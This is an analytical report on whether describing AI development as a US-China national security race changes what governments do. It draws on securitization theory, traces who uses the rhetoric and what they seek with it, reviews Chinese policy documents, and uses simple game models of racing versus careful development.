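# Does framing AI as a national security race change state behaviour?

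## What does it mean to frame AI as a national security race?

Governments, companies and commentators often frame the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between nations, above all the United States and China, that one of them will win and that a country must win to protect its national security. To frame an issue is to describe it so that some of its features stand out and some responses seem natural. Scholars and officials disagree about how much the race framing matters. Some think it changes what governments do, while others think governments would have done much the same anyway, for reasons of money and power, and that "race" is only a label for what they do.

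On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration published a good example of this framing, an AI strategy headed "Winning the Race". In the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), three senior officials, including Marco Rubio as national security adviser, write that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. The introduction does not name the rival. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, took it to be China, and the plan's later pages on chips and Chinese influence support her reading.

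After its introduction, the AI Action Plan lists more than 90 federal actions, according to *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Katten. They include faster permits for data centres, tighter export controls (legal limits on selling listed goods abroad, here chiefly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them), retraining for workers and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If the same officials, with the same facts about chips, electricity and Chinese models, had described AI as a promising industry or as a hazard, much of the list would probably have survived. Another law firm, McDermott Will & Emery, noted in *White House Releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) that the plan mirrors aims the president already had, such as deregulation and domestic manufacturing. It is harder to imagine new controls on parts for chip-making machines without a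 rival.

### Security as a speech act

The best-known theory of how such descriptions work comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars. Ole Wæver set out its core in a 1995 essay, *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He treated the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. Most writers had treated security as a condition to be measured and increased. On Wæver's account, something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. An official who does so takes the issue out of ordinary political bargaining and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

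Wæver's main example is Eastern Europe in the Cold War. The communist governments tied public order to the survival of the system, so they could treat almost any demand for change as an attack on the state. Reformers had to keep their challenges below the level at which a government would invoke security. In 1989, invoking security stopped working. The regimes had lacked legitimacy for years, but now support collapsed within the elites themselves, and nobody wanted to call the country to order. Wæver calls this a speech-act failure, and he thinks the possibility of failure is part of what such an act means.

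*Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) gave the theory the vocabulary that scholars still use. A *securitizing actor* presents something as an *existential threat* to a *referent object*, which is whatever the actor claims is in danger, and asks an *audience* to accept *exceptional measures*, meaning action outside the normal rules. This attempt is a *securitizing move*. It becomes *securitization* only if the relevant audience accepts it, which can happen even when the danger isn't real, as long as it is persuasive. In an interview for Canada's foreign ministry, Buzan said that sending Danish peacekeepers to Bosnia was normal politics, even though they were soldiers, because Denmark's survival did not depend on it. Wæver calls politics outside the normal rules "panic politics".

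The Action Plan fits the definition of a securitising move quite well. Senior officials are the actors, the nation and its technological dominance are the referent object, and the threat is that a rival gets there first. But the plan contains few exceptional measures. The White House would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards defence needs, to fund new manufacturing, and would exempt many data centre projects from a full environmental review. It also wants cloud companies to promise the military priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Nearly everything else is guidance, grants and meetings, and the law firm McDermott Will & Emery describes the plan as a set of nonbinding goals.

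It is also hard to tell who accepts the framing. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects endorsements of the plan. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, praises the "mission to win the AI race", while the Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives, welcomes the work on infrastructure, permits and training without mentioning a race. The White House chose these endorsements, so they are not a representative sample of opinion, but they show that people can support the measures without accepting the threat framing. Audiences abroad may reject both. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) discusses American warnings that European reliance on Chinese AI hardware is a security threat, and considers their prospects uncertain because European firms can weigh commercial ties and good experiences against them.

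### What the critics changed

Stritzel (2007) identified a tension at the centre of the theory. If uttering the word is the act, the audience has nothing to add, but if the audience has to agree, the word alone does rather little, and one needs to know who is speaking, to whom and in what circumstances. Thierry Balzacq had taken the second view in 2005, arguing that success depends on a speaker's ability to fit the claim to the listeners and the moment. Paul Roe, writing on Britain's decision to invade Iraq, distinguished the public, which can give a government moral support, from parliament, which alone can give it formal support. Other critics objected that the theory looks only at leaders' speeches, and only at the moment of speaking, although a sense of threat may build up over years through images and habits.

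Vuori answered that taking context seriously does not require giving up the idea of a speech act, because each speech act changes the context for the next. That seems right for AI, since officials who called it a race in 2025 were speaking to listeners who had heard the word for years.

Another criticism concerns the requirement for exceptional measures. In *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, Rita Floyd points out that governments often meet threats with ordinary policies, which would not count as success by the 1998 standard. She also objects that scholars set that standard, rather than the people who practise security. She proposes instead that securitization succeeds when the actor, or somebody acting on the actor's instructions, changes behaviour after the move and justifies the change by the threat. Of all the versions, this one comes closest to the question about states,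 because it defines success by behaviour. Its weakness is that a government that was going to build data centres anyway can cite the race when it builds them, and Floyd's test would count that as a success.

The Paris School studies officials' routine work instead of speeches, and holds that they make security as they use databases, surveillance equipment and forms. Croft's survey of European security theory lists this "insecuritization theory" of Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans beside Copenhagen's. In AI, an example would be a licensing officer checking where a shipment of chips ended up. This work can grow without anyone declaring an emergency, so someone who reads only the speeches will miss part of what a state does.

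Two further ideas come from the Copenhagen School. *Desecuritization* moves an issue back into ordinary politics, and Wæver generally preferred it ("less security, more politics!"). He saw an example in West Germany's policy of détente, which accepted the status quo in Europe so that Eastern governments would have less excuse to treat contact with the West as a danger. *Macrosecuritization* presents an issue as a threat to humanity, or to some other grouping larger than a state. A 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, did this by listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such attempts have tended to fail because of great-power rivalry.

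### Threat, risk and normal politics

People can talk about security without naming an enemy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies a distinction from research on climate policy to 25 American texts on AI from government, experts and the press. In *threat logic*, speakers name an adversary, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures, including secrecy. In *risk logic*, they describe possible harms, often caused by nobody in particular, and call for precautions and safety margins. In *normal politics*, they treat the issue as one good to be traded off against others.

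The Action Plan has the word "race" on its cover, but it does not treat every item as part of a race. It combines threat logic, risk logic and normal politics. The export controls follow threat logic. The White House wants to deny "foreign adversaries" advanced chips, and suggests using the chips' location features to check that they have not reached the wrong country. The section on incident response follows risk logic. AI systems may fail, so agencies should add AI to their existing playbooks for cyber incidents. The proposals to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI are normal politics, and could appear in any labour department's programme.

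Wæver's essay suggests one reason for the split. Security language developed around conflicts in which one side tries to force its will on another, so he doubted that it suited environmental damage, which is mostly unintended. An AI failure at a power station is similar because there is no opponent to deter, and precaution is the obvious response.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also measured how the logics vary between speakers, by tagging passages with codes such as "militarization" and "regulation". They compared President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise Congress and the president. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32% respectively. They conclude that an institution's mandate shapes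 which logic it uses. They also suspect that the party in power plays a part, but call that evidence inconclusive. However, a national security commission would be expected to write about the military, and counting codes measures vocabulary, which may not have affected policy. The content of Biden's order, which they also discuss, is better evidence. The order framed AI as a national security risk and required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results, but duties of this kind are standard in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where they are not considered emergency measures.

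### Three claims inside the word "race"

The race framing combines three claims: that AI is a security matter, that it is a race, and that the race has a single winner. Each can be true without the others. The Action Plan makes all three within a few lines in its first pages, so readers can easily accept them all on evidence that supports only one.

AI can be a security matter without a race. The plan's biosecurity section addresses the risk that malicious people might use AI to help make a pathogen, and proposes that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who screen their customers. Americans would be safer if China did the same. A race can also exist without threatening anybody's survival, as when companies compete for customers. Levie's praise for the "mission to win" seems to refer to this kind of race.

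The claim that the race will have a single winner requires something like a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, and that lead has to last. The White House makes a weaker claim, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". Second place in a contest over standards and markets is usually still worth having. Other passages are hard to reconcile with a final victory. Page 22 describes the risks in American models as a likely preview of what adversaries will possess "in the near future", which implies that rivals will soon catch up. Page 5 identifies slow adoption by large organisations as the obstacle to AI's full potential, and reaching a finishing line first would hardly fix that. Unlike the space race, which had the Moon, the AI race has no agreed finishing line, though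 some commentators would put it at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans.

The claims also support different policies. If AI is only a security matter, a government has reason to test models, guard them against theft and screen for misuse. If it is also a race, the government has reason to hurry. If the race can have only one winner, any agreement with the rival looks like a mistake, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that at the extreme a state might strike another's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead. AI policy then takes on what Wæver, following the military theorist Clausewitz, describes as the logic of war, in which each side has reason to commit everything it has and the outcome is victory or defeat.

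Even so, the framing may well be accurate. The Hill, a Washington newspaper, reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it. Officials practise threat inflation when they present a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Whether they do so is a separate question from whether their description changes policy, because an accurate description can change policy too.

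### What counts as state behaviour

This report counts four kinds of government action as state behaviour: what a government spends; what laws it makes, repeals or declines to make; what it keeps secret or requires others to disclose; and what it agrees or refuses to agree with its rivals. Speeches and strategies do not count, so the Action Plan alone is not evidence of changed behaviour, though an export rule that followed from it would be. The conduct of companies counts only where a government orders it or pays for it.

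Securitization theory explains how an issue comes to be treated as a security matter, but not whether that changes what states do. Wæver also rejected the idea that it should explain why actors try to securitize an issue. A government may convince its audience and then do what its budget office had already planned, or convince nobody and carry out the same plan anyway. Showing that the framing mattered requires either a comparison with another period, country or technology where the interests were similar but the framing was different, or evidence from inside a decision that the framing changed someone's choice.

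## Who describes AI as a race, and since when?

The American framing of AI as a race dates from at least the autumn of 2016, when Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing by warning that ceding leadership in AI to China, Russia and others could have "grave implications for national security", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Most accounts date it to 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan gave Americans a document to cite, but it cannot be the whole cause of a framing that preceded it.

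In the plan, China's State Council set out to protect national security and "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in a new stage of international competition over AI. It wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an AI industry worth $150 billion, according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In October 2018 Xi Jinping told a study session that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites his remark alongside similar American ones.

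### How Washington took it up

The fullest account of the American reaction is journalist Yi-Ling Liu's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, which draws on a 2026 paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ranked the contest equal to or above the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. When senators questioned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

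Federal bodies then adopted the argument. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, reported in 2021 that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and the machines that make them. Liu, following a report in WIRED, traces the work to a few officials, among them Jason Matheny, who had served with the commission. This connects the framing fairly directly to state action, but the people involved may have wanted the controls anyway, and may have found "race" a convenient way to argue for them.

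Biden's aides seem to have framed AI as a race with China more in private than in public. His 2023 executive order focused on AI's risks, yet in January 2025 reporters from the news site Axios recalled that every background conversation with his senior team "came back to China". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the passage, which says the aides also worried about problems such as misinformation and lost jobs but were "unusually blunt" that beating China mattered most. These conversations were not quite private, and the aides may have been shaping their message for the press too. Still, measuring this administration's framing from its published documents will probably understate how much it saw AI as a race.

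In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up AGI development. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". The Action Plan came out six months later.

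By 2026 the phrase was so common in Congress that some members had tired of it. At a hearing in January, Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, worried that "we just keep saying it" and asked what strategies lay behind the words, Roll Call reports. Later that month, during debate on a bill to let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries, Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told colleagues that the country was in an AI arms race with China.

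### Measuring the framing

For *Mainframes* (2020), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019, in Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs*, for descriptions of AI development as a contest between two or more actors. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015, before Cruz's hearing and China's plan. Most writers used the framing to explain events, but a growing share used it to urge a change of policy or mentioned it to criticise it. Among Americans who used it to urge change, the largest groups came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, the French and Russian governments stood out.

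The 2015 peak is less surprising given that CSET counted rivalry between companies, and even a "two-man contest", alongside arms races. Its measure is therefore much broader than the framing of AI as a national security race. The search also covered only three outlets and ended three years before ChatGPT's release.

Later researchers have mostly read documents closely instead of tracking counts over time. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared the National Security Commission's 2019 interim report with Biden's order, and counted 696 references to China in the report. Their figures do not describe the commission's better-known 2021 report. In a 2020 paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, "militarization" made up 43.7% of the codes they assigned, about four times its share in the commission's report. That figure mostly reflects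 what Congress had asked the service to write about. Their sample of 25 texts, picked by hand from one country, cannot show how widespread the race framing was or when it spread.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, more directly addresses who persuades whom. Industry witnesses linked lightly regulated AI development to American values and warned senators against copying China's rules, and several senators then made the same link. This may be an example of an audience accepting a securitizing move. However, senators had been talking about losing to China since at least 2016, so the witnesses may have told them what they already believed.

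### What people asked for in its name

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The requests below, reported by Transformer and Roll Call, support at least her point that China is invoked for many different purposes.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI |
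| Anthropic | Tighter export controls |
| Nvidia | Looser export controls, so that other countries use American technology |
| OpenAI | Faster building of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data |
| Lobby groups with money from Meta or Andreessen Horowitz | Fewer state laws on AI |
| Representative Andy Barr, Republican | More coal power for data centres |
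| Representative Gregory Meeks, Democrat | Restrictions on selling the most advanced chips to China |

OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan, where it made its requests, mentioned China more than 30 times, at least once for every proposal. Palantir and Scale AI had sales to gain. In the years when they were pressing this case, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won a deal worth $249 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Liu puts its size at over $1.5 billion.

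Companies' requests have also changed. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, describes companies using the arms-race argument from the mid-2010s mainly to fend off regulation, including a federal privacy law and antitrust bills. In the two years or so before the paper was written, the argument was also used to support subsidies, public investment and export controls. Nvidia and Oracle objected to the export controls, which cut them off from customers.

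Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than Liu's catalogue of requests and concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Public advertisements and filings are good evidence that these actors promoted the story, but it is harder to show that they constructed it. No one has shown that Cruz was repeating a company's filing in 2016, and China's own plan referred to seizing the initiative. Liu also discloses an interest, in that the foundation Open Philanthropy, the main funder of Transformer, funded several of the institutions she credits with shaping Biden's policy, including CSET.

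### People who mean it

Liu accepts that some who talk of a race are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and several have explained their reasons. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, told senators that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" over critical technologies. He pointed to its "dual circulation" policy, which he described as an effort to make China independent of foreign supplies while making the rest of the world depend on Chinese ones. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* describes a House hearing at which the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch argued that AI will transform every battlefield as well as every industry. Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for information policy, told Roll Call that countries that adopt Chinese technology may also adopt Beijing's habits of monitoring citizens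 and suppressing dissent.

These arguments could have arisen without any company inventing them, and some sceptics accept part of the case. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, calls the race framing "incomplete" but says that "the competition itself is real". He objects to using the framing to "unlock" policies, such as overriding state laws, that he thinks Congress should judge on their merits.

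A commercial interest also does not settle whether a belief is sincere. Anthropic sells AI and wants China to have fewer chips, while Nvidia sells chips and wants to export more of them. Each says its preferred policy is how America wins. At most one of them can be right about the policy, but both may well believe what they say.

### Which race?

They disagree so completely because they are talking about different races. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, many of Biden's officials were thinking of a race to AGI. They thought AGI might be close, might arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it a decisive strategic advantage. If that is right, the obvious policy is to keep advanced chips away from China for as long as possible.

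Several of Trump's advisers do not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a distraction". David Sacks, then the administration's AI "czar", described a race for market share, saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On this view it can make sense to sell chips to China, because Chinese developers who rely on American hardware have less reason to build their own. The administration has allowed exports of some less advanced AI chips to China. When Meeks attacked this in January 2026, he also described AI as a race, saying the policy was "ceding our advantages in the AI race".

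A third group means a military race. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment (systems not quite pursuing the goals people intend). Wang told a House subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into war-fighting fastest wins. An army could win that race without the best model by using a slightly worse one sooner and in more places.

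The meaning of "race" also affects third countries. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a government preparing for war with China would keep its best systems away from any country that might leak them, while a government seeking economic supremacy is in something more like a race to secure oil, where the aim is to control supply.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that no version of the race has a winner. They point out that AI knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods private, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson allow that some technological leads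 have lasted decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines, where the advantage lies in factories and in know-how that is hard to write down. They also allow that AI able to improve itself could widen a lead quickly, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. The AGI version of the race depends heavily on whether self-improvement compounds, and the o1 example will do little to persuade someone who expects that it will.

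### What Chinese officials write

Whether there is a race to AGI also depends on whether China is in it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, says the existing race to AGI is mainly between companies with headquarters in the United States. China's stated policy gives this view a good deal of support. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for its AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the *People's Daily*, China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

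Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese term that English speakers usually translate as "AGI" is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes the two. It defines AGI as AI that matches or beats people at every cognitive task, and China's "general AI" as systems with broad abilities that planners want for goals such as factory productivity. The Commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024.

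In March 2026, however, the 15th Five-Year Plan included a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. Liu considers the wording too cautious to commit Beijing to anything. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI do say they want AGI, though their companies spend far less on it than American ones do. Chinese scientists disagree about how to achieve it. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

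Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher who testified to Congress in April 2026, says China is running "several different AI races", including one for more efficient models. Chhabra would reply that dominance is the goal, whatever the documents call it. Leaders might prefer to hide such an ambition, so official silence is weak evidence and their conduct is a better guide. A state programme to build AGI on the American model would need to pool the country's computing power, and Liu reports no concerted effort by Beijing to do so.

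Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, reconstructed the stories about AI in American, Chinese and EU government papers. They found grounds to expect a sharper race between the United States and China, and suggested that the pursuit of status may be one of its causes. This race is for global leadership, which Beijing has openly sought since 2017, so their findings need not contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes about a race to superintelligence.

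In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) reached a compatible result from 34 strategy papers by the same three powers. All three mostly treat AI as a tool of national interest, and seldom as a superintelligence. Chinese papers stress economic transformation, although one describes AI weapons like "killer bees". Schmid and her colleagues prefer "innovation race" to "arms race" because the three powers also cooperate, and care about wealth and status as well as security.

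The framing is weaker elsewhere. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. Because of the race narrative, they had expected governments to split into camps, but they instead describe different approaches to shared priorities.

The way China describes AI may change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that China, even if it is not racing now, will feel compelled to start if the American description of AI as a race takes hold. In that case, the papers Beijing has published since 2017 would be a poor guide to what it does next.

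## How could calling something a race change what a state does?

Calling AI a race could change what a rival does. China, for example, could begin racing because Americans kept saying it already was. Race talk could also change policy at home by pushing AI up the agenda, uniting groups that would not otherwise vote together, moving decisions to security agencies and emergency laws, or making objectors look disloyal. Game theorists have modelled the effect on a rival in some detail, but the case for the domestic effects rests more on argument than on measurement.

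### Attention and coalitions

Legislators can deal with only a few issues at a time, and most AI policy, such as permits, procurement and testing standards, is dull. A threat gives them a reason to deal with it this year. A race adds a rival to measure progress against and a sense that any delay means falling behind.

Describing AI as a race can unite people who want different things. One legislator wants jobs in a district with data centres, another wants a larger defence budget, and another distrusts Beijing over human rights. All of them can vote for a bill on computing power without accepting each other's reasons. This should work better for spending than for restrictions, because each group can get a share of the spending, while some of the people who talk about a race would lose from restrictions. For example, talk of a race cannot settle the dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic over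 chip exports.

Alarm can also favour cooperation. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them describe the years around 1945 as a time when a sense of crisis made extreme proposals respectable. Fear of the bomb put international control on the agenda. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations, would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. It failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

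### Who decides, and under which law

A science or commerce committee takes evidence mostly in public, from companies, universities and consumer groups, and sees AI as something to promote and regulate. A defence or intelligence agency hears from people with security clearances, and its job is to watch adversaries. If responsibility for AI moves from the committee to the agency, officials start asking different questions about it, even if nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

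The law can have a similar effect. Legislatures often grant governments powers that they can use only after an official finds that national security or an emergency requires them. Wæver's idea of security as a speech act is almost literally true here, because the official's finding makes the powers available without a new vote. The public does not have to accept the claim, and may never hear of it. This also gives officials who already want the powers a reason to describe a problem as an emergency or a threat to national security.

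Security agencies keep more secrets, which makes their decisions harder to correct. One study that Hatz reviews uses the early nuclear years to argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. Agencies also tend to outlast the political mood that created them. An agency set up to track Chinese AI will keep writing reports about it, and those reports will give the next government grounds for concern, so race rhetoric may affect policy long after people have stopped using it.

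### Making objections costly

Rhetoric can also work without persuading anybody. Krebs and Jackson, in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, argue that persuasion is a troublesome concept, both in theory and as something to study, and that scholars would do better to treat rhetoric as a kind of coercion. On this view, a speaker wins by leaving opponents without a reply that their public would accept, and what the opponents privately think matters little.

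In 2025, Senator Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes him as saying that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". He was claiming both that there is a race with China and that regulation would lose it. A senator who wants regulation and denies the race risks sounding naive, or indifferent to who wins. It is much safer to accept the race and argue that well-tested systems will help America win it. If most supporters of regulation do this, the debate shifts from whether AI needs rules to which rules help to win. A rule on privacy or the treatment of workers then becomes hard to defend, because its merits have nothing to do with China.

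*Mutually Assured Deregulation* concludes that the race narrative limits what regulators attempt at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. That may be right, but a lack of objections is hard to interpret, since legislators who do not object may simply agree. By 2026 some members of Congress did object, but Representative Meeks kept the race framing when he attacked the administration's chip exports, roughly as one would expect from Krebs and Jackson's theory.

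### Beliefs about the rival

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to be safer make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming law-abiding neighbours. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended. Some AI can likewise be used for both defence and attack. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software will also find them in a rival's.

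Calling something a race can change what a state does because each side has to guess what the other will do. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. All of them prefer stag to rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that another will run after a rabbit does better to chase one himself. If he voices his suspicion, the others begin to doubt him and become more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too, even if his suspicion was groundless at the start.

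Officials who overlook the dilemma also misread how others respond to their actions. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether a country with no aggressive plans had anything to fear from the NATO treaty. Acheson said it did not, and that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a rival that objects proves its guilt. An American official who reasons this way about chip controls could take China's spending on its own chip industry as proof that China had been racing all along.

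A description can also remove an option from consideration. Jervis reprints a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compares what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did and if both did. It recommends building, but never mentions that neither might build. People who say that either America or China will win the AI race leave out much the same possibility.

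Jervis thinks too little suspicion can also be a mistake. In the 1930s the British were so worried about provoking a needless conflict that they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Likewise, a government can be worse off if it refuses to call a real race a race.

### A game with two states

A simple game can show when beliefs of this kind matter. Two states each choose whether to race or to develop AI carefully, accepting delays for safety. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

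| | The rival is careful | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state is careful | 4 | 0 |
| The state races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the state thinks the rival will be careful with probability p. The expected value of being careful is then 4p, and that of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Being careful is the better choice only if 4p > p + 2, which means p > 2/3.

If the state begins with p at 0.8, care yields 3.2 and racing yields 2.8, so the state is careful. If a year of speeches and briefings about Chinese ambitions then lowers p to 0.5, care yields 2 and racing yields 2.5, so the state races, even though the technology, the budget and the rival's actual plans have not changed.

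The rival is making the same calculation and can see that the state has begun to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks the Manhattan Project for AGI that a congressional commission proposed in 2024 could start the race it was meant to answer. Both states would then get 2 when they could have had 4. The officials who had predicted a race would seem to have been right, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the prediction had helped cause the race.

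A small chance that an opponent is aggressive can lead even leaders who prefer peace to attack. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models two leaders who each know their own cost of attacking but not the other's. Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 9, that attacking a peaceful opponent gains 1, and that being peaceful when attacked loses 10. Only leaders with a cost below 1, one in nine, want to attack whatever the other does. But because one opponent in nine will attack, a leader with a cost between 1 and 2 does better to attack too. Knowing that, so does a leader with a cost between 2 and 3. The reasoning continues until leaders attack whatever their cost, although eight in nine would have chosen peace if they had been sure the other would too.

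Talk can also stop the spiral. Baliga and Sjöström show that if leaders can exchange messages before they act, one possible outcome is that they almost always keep the peace. This holds even for "cheap talk", meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly change either side's payoffs. But the peaceful outcome exists only if leaders who truly want to attack are rare. When the opponent is likely to be one of them, no reassurance will work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a harder case, in which a state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to convince its rival, which might otherwise attack first, that it will not use the advantage to override the rival's sovereignty. In that model, what the state gains by exploiting its advantage depends partly on the signal it sent earlier, so reassurance need not be cheap talk. The promise of "global dominance" in the Action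 Plan's introduction is presumably a signal too, and a bad one for reassuring a rival.

Third parties can also influence the choices of those in a conflict. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2025), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, ran a laboratory experiment in which a third party with private information and an interest in the result sent a public message to two players in conflict. Hawkish messages made hawkish choices more likely and dovish messages made them less likely, largely regardless of what the sender stood to gain. Officials, unlike the subjects, can consult intelligence services, but if they are as trusting as the subjects were, companies with something to sell could still influence them by talking of a race.

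### When talk about intentions changes nothing

If the payoff for racing against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. This is more than the 4p from being careful, whatever the probability p that the rival is careful. Even a state that is certain its rival will be careful will race, because 5 is better than 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither suspicion nor reassurance about the rival changes the state's choice.

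*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a game of this type. Each country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and if alignment work slows capability down, every country cuts that work to the minimum. This result is close to an assumption, because the formula leaves out the harm an accident would do. A country would gain from speed even if the multiple were zero and it did not care about its rival.

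However, talk may matter before that point by persuading a state that the prize is 5. President Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, is a claim about how much there is to win, not about China's intentions. Claims about how much there is to lose can have a similar effect. If a state would not survive being careful while its rival races, and its payoff in that case is −2 instead of 0, then care requires p to be above 0.8. A state that put p at 0.75 would have been careful before and will now race, even though its opinion of the rival has not changed.

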